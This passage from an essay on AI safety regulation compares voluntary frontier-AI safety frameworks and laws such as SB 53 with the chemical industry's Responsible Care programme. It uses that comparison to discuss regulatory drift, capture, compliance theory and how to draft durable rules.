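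They also compared the years before and after the launch. From 1990, the yearly rate of improvement rose by 10.8 percentage points for non-members and by 1.7 points for members. One possible reason for the difference is that the programme turned public attention towards companies outside it.

The study's models explain only a small part of the variation, and members may have looked dirtier at the start because they reported more carefully. But later work with more data reached a similar conclusion. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and accounted for companies having chosen to join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants. The programme may have done better on accidents. Members' plants seem to have had them less often,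 though estimates of the difference vary more than fourfold.

King and Lenox concluded that such programmes may need sanctions from "informed outsiders". The industry association replied, in The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), that it had already replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with third-party verification. From 2005, every member needed outside certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) compared 821 plants and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents either. The certifiers examined how a company managed its plants, much as the Illinois auditors will examine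 whether a developer followed its framework.

### How far the chemical precedent applies to AI

Voluntary safety frameworks resemble Responsible Care in the ways that mattered most to King and Lenox. Each developer sets its own limits and assesses itself, and one company's accident damages every company's reputation. King and Lenox noted that a trade association can respond to this kind of threat by working on public perception instead of the underlying problem.

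Frontier AI differs in having perhaps a dozen developers, and small groups regulate themselves more easily. American nuclear operators did so with apparent success after the Three Mile Island accident, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission backed their programme and could shut a plant down. No US official yet has comparable power over AI models.

The frameworks are also no longer purely voluntary, so another study is a closer match. In the 1990s, 14 states adopted laws requiring plants to review their own processes and set their own goals and procedures for reducing toxic chemicals, just as SB 53 requires developers to write their own frameworks. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared just over 31,000 plants and found that those under such laws cut their releases more than other plants did, so a legal duty to plan can work even when plants write their own plans.

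But the plants also had to publish their emissions every year, and AI has no equivalent figure. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* found that when states increased their monitoring of polluters, reported releases could go up or down, depending on whether regulators could verify the reports. Reports of AI incidents are similarly ambiguous, because a doubling in reports of lost control could mean that the models have become worse or that companies are reporting more honestly.

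The chemical studies are therefore good evidence against trusting a framework because it exists, and weak evidence about what enforceable framework laws will do.

### The same words with a different effect

In 2005, the political economists Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen described several ways that institutions change without anyone abolishing them. In conversion, people redirect an institution to a new purpose. In drift, the rules stay the same while circumstances change.

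Drift best explains what happened to the compute threshold. As algorithms improved, the same threshold covered fewer capable models, without anyone having to lobby against it. Conversion fits compute reporting, which the Commerce Department justified partly by the needs of the defence industry. It also fits the testing institutes, although their new security purpose still includes much of the old one.

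People deliberately removed the duty to stop, so neither process explains its loss. New York's lawmakers struck it out in a negotiated amendment, and Anthropic removed its version with a long public explanation. Describing the loss as gradual would obscure who made these decisions.

### Who decides what counts as compliance

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how employers responded to American civil rights law, which banned discrimination but included little detail on what employers had to do. Employers created grievance procedures and equal opportunity offices. She later argued that courts came to treat such structures as evidence that the employer had obeyed the law. King and Lenox cite her finding that the most visible organisations were the most likely to adopt grievance procedures, which matches the pattern in their own data.

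SB 53 fits this account well because it made the companies' own frameworks the standard. The law has also influenced those frameworks. Zhu noticed that Anthropic, in its compliance framework, promises a changelog with justifications within thirty days of a material update, repeating the statute's requirement almost word for word.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI may become the best test of Edelman's account. If the court accepts the company's policies as proof that it took reasonable care, the account will gain a strong supporting example. The court could instead use those policies against OpenAI by holding it liable for falling short of them.

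Theories of regulatory capture make the stronger claim that industry bends the rules to serve itself. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how this happens, and 15 named agenda-setting, or influence over which problems officials work on. According to the AI Accountability Lab, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) identified 249 cases fitting known patterns of capture in 100 news articles about the EU AI Act talks and the summits in Britain, South Korea and France.

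These studies show that industry influence is common and that experts worry about it, but not how often it altered a clause, since a company can lobby hard and still lose. Successive drafts of a bill are better evidence of that. The requirement for outside evaluation disappeared from bills in California and New York after objections, as capture would predict. But Illinois then passed its audit requirement without a single vote against it in the House.

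Some critics see the safety community as part of the problem. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists in the "bootleggers and Baptists" theory. The theory is named after two groups that supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the bootleggers for profit and the Baptists on principle. In its strict form, it predicts rules that burden small rivals. The state laws do nearly the opposite, because their main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

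A weaker version of the claim is that legislatures pass only what the leading companies already do. This describes California's law and New York's final text quite well, and Illinois only partly. It does not describe Europe, where the Commission can order a model off the market and Meta refused to sign the code. Critics should also say which rules would suit a company before a bill passes, because afterwards they can cite any rule the company accepts as proof of their claim.

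### When rules adopted for show become binding

Insincere promises can still put pressure on the companies that make them. In *Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment?* (2012), Patrick Haack, Dennis Schoeneborn and Christopher Wickert studied the Equator Principles, a voluntary standard for banks that finance large projects such as dams. They argued that a bank may adopt such a standard for appearance and then become trapped by its own statements, because staff and campaigners expect it to live up to them.

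The trade magazine Chemical Processing makes a similar case for Responsible Care. It argues that the later audits and mandatory compliance were remarkable, even if the industry began the programme to head off regulation. The certification studies limit how much this proves, because the programme came to bind its members to more procedures with no measurable effect on emissions.

The AI example is OpenAI's assurances about monitoring and secure testing, which required little of the company when it made them and are now evidence in California's lawsuit.

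Legal enforcement of a company's promise protects people only if the promise still contains something worth enforcing when the law takes effect. Anthropic dropped the rest of its pause promise eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. The law may not have been the cause, since Anthropic began softening the promise in 2024, but the order of events shows the danger, because a company usually has time to revise a promise before a court can enforce it.

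### What might have happened anyway

None of the five explanations tells us how much the safety community mattered, and two problems make that hard to find out.

AI safety advocates never lost all their access. They left the White House but kept working on state bills, the European code and company policies. The record therefore contains few rules that other people had to maintain without them. It mostly shows what happens when access becomes patchier, and the duty to stop disappeared in several places where advocates still had access.

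The second is that governments and companies might have reached similar rules without them. Toxicity-weighted emissions from the chemical industry fell by nearly half during King and Lenox's study of Responsible Care. Someone who looked only at members, without the study's comparison group, would have credited the programme with the fall. Lenox told The Duke Chronicle that the main causes were public pressure and more efficient production.

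In AI, the parts that survived are also the ones officials could most easily have invented themselves. In the 1990s, fourteen states required factories to write their own plans, and industries from aviation to nuclear power report incidents and hire auditors. The unusual part in 2023 was the rule that a developer must stop if its model has a named capability and the named safeguard is not in place. Without that rule, a published framework looks much like what a nervous industry would have produced on its own.

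Shared wording can help to separate borrowing from coincidence. Suppose that we start with even odds that the drafters of Biden's order took 10²⁶ from the safety researchers, and that they would certainly have used that number if they had. If drafters working alone would have chosen it with probability *p*, the chance that they borrowed it is

1 / (1 + *p*).

If four powers of ten are equally likely, *p* is a quarter and the answer is 80 per cent. But 10²⁶ was the first power of ten above the compute used to train the largest models of the time, so it was a natural choice for anyone who wanted to cover only future models. If that raises *p* to a half, the answer falls to 67 per cent. Odd details are better evidence of copying than sensible ones, which drafters are more likely to choose independently. New York's preamble matches California's except for one conjunction, so there is almost no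 doubt about where it came from.

Drafting records would help more, because dated drafts and comments can show who proposed a clause and who removed it. Researchers can sometimes get these records through public records requests. But the records can't show whether an official would have thought of the clause on their own a month later.

The remaining method is to compare places the researchers reached with places they did not, but the latter are hard to find. South Korea adopted the same compute threshold only after the United States had used it, and a Chinese developer signed the Seoul commitments. Comparing dates helps a little more. The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, from April 2021, had no compute threshold. But ChatGPT appeared before the final law, and it might have led officials to add one without researchers' help.

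### How to draft against each failure

Patashnik and Weaver (2020) complain in *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability* that policy analysts ask whether a proposal can pass but rarely whether it will gain supporters afterwards. Each explanation suggests something to include in the text while it is still being written.

A law should state its purpose and let someone update its threshold, to guard against drift and conversion. Europe's dispute over whether to raise or lower its threshold shows why the power to update needs a stated purpose. A clause saying that the threshold exists to identify models that could help an amateur make a biological weapon would settle the direction. It would also help with the problem Edelman found, since a judge could ask whether a company's framework served that purpose rather than whether the company had a framework. The European Commission has the power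 to update its threshold but has left it unchanged, so that power is not enough by itself. If the threshold changed on a schedule unless officials objected, updates would not depend on officials finding the time.

A law needs an independent checker to prevent decoupling, and evidence from the chemical industry gives a fairly specific picture of what kind. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, an essay for Dartmouth's Tuck School of Business, King writes that effective programmes share outside pressure that can discipline members, impartial evaluation, and a forum for revising the rules. Certification of management systems provided only the evaluation. An AI auditor should therefore test the model as well as check the paperwork, and send an unredacted report to an official who can act on it. Auditors also give the law a group with an interest in its survival, as Patashnik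 would recommend, although their interest is in having more audits, not necessarily better ones.

The easiest safeguard to adopt is Zhu's proposal that companies list every material change to their frameworks. He found that companies left fewer changes unmentioned when their accounts contained more separate items. Readers can learn little about what changed from the length of a general justification. A list would not prevent a company from weakening its framework, but it would let people see the weakening while they could still object.

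If the largest developers can block whatever they dislike, advocates should try to write into law what those companies already do, before they stop doing it. The European code and the state laws partly did this with frameworks, but they left companies free to lower their own standards. A statutory minimum would prevent that. Companies might respond by doing less before such a law passes, so this approach works best for safeguards they have already built.

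Some of this advice conflicts, because a threshold that officials can easily tighten can be loosened just as easily by their successors, while a rule that is hard to change is exposed to drift. One answer is to let a regulator extend the law to more models but allow only the legislature to exempt them. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, does the reverse by letting the Under Secretary raise the compute threshold but never lower it.
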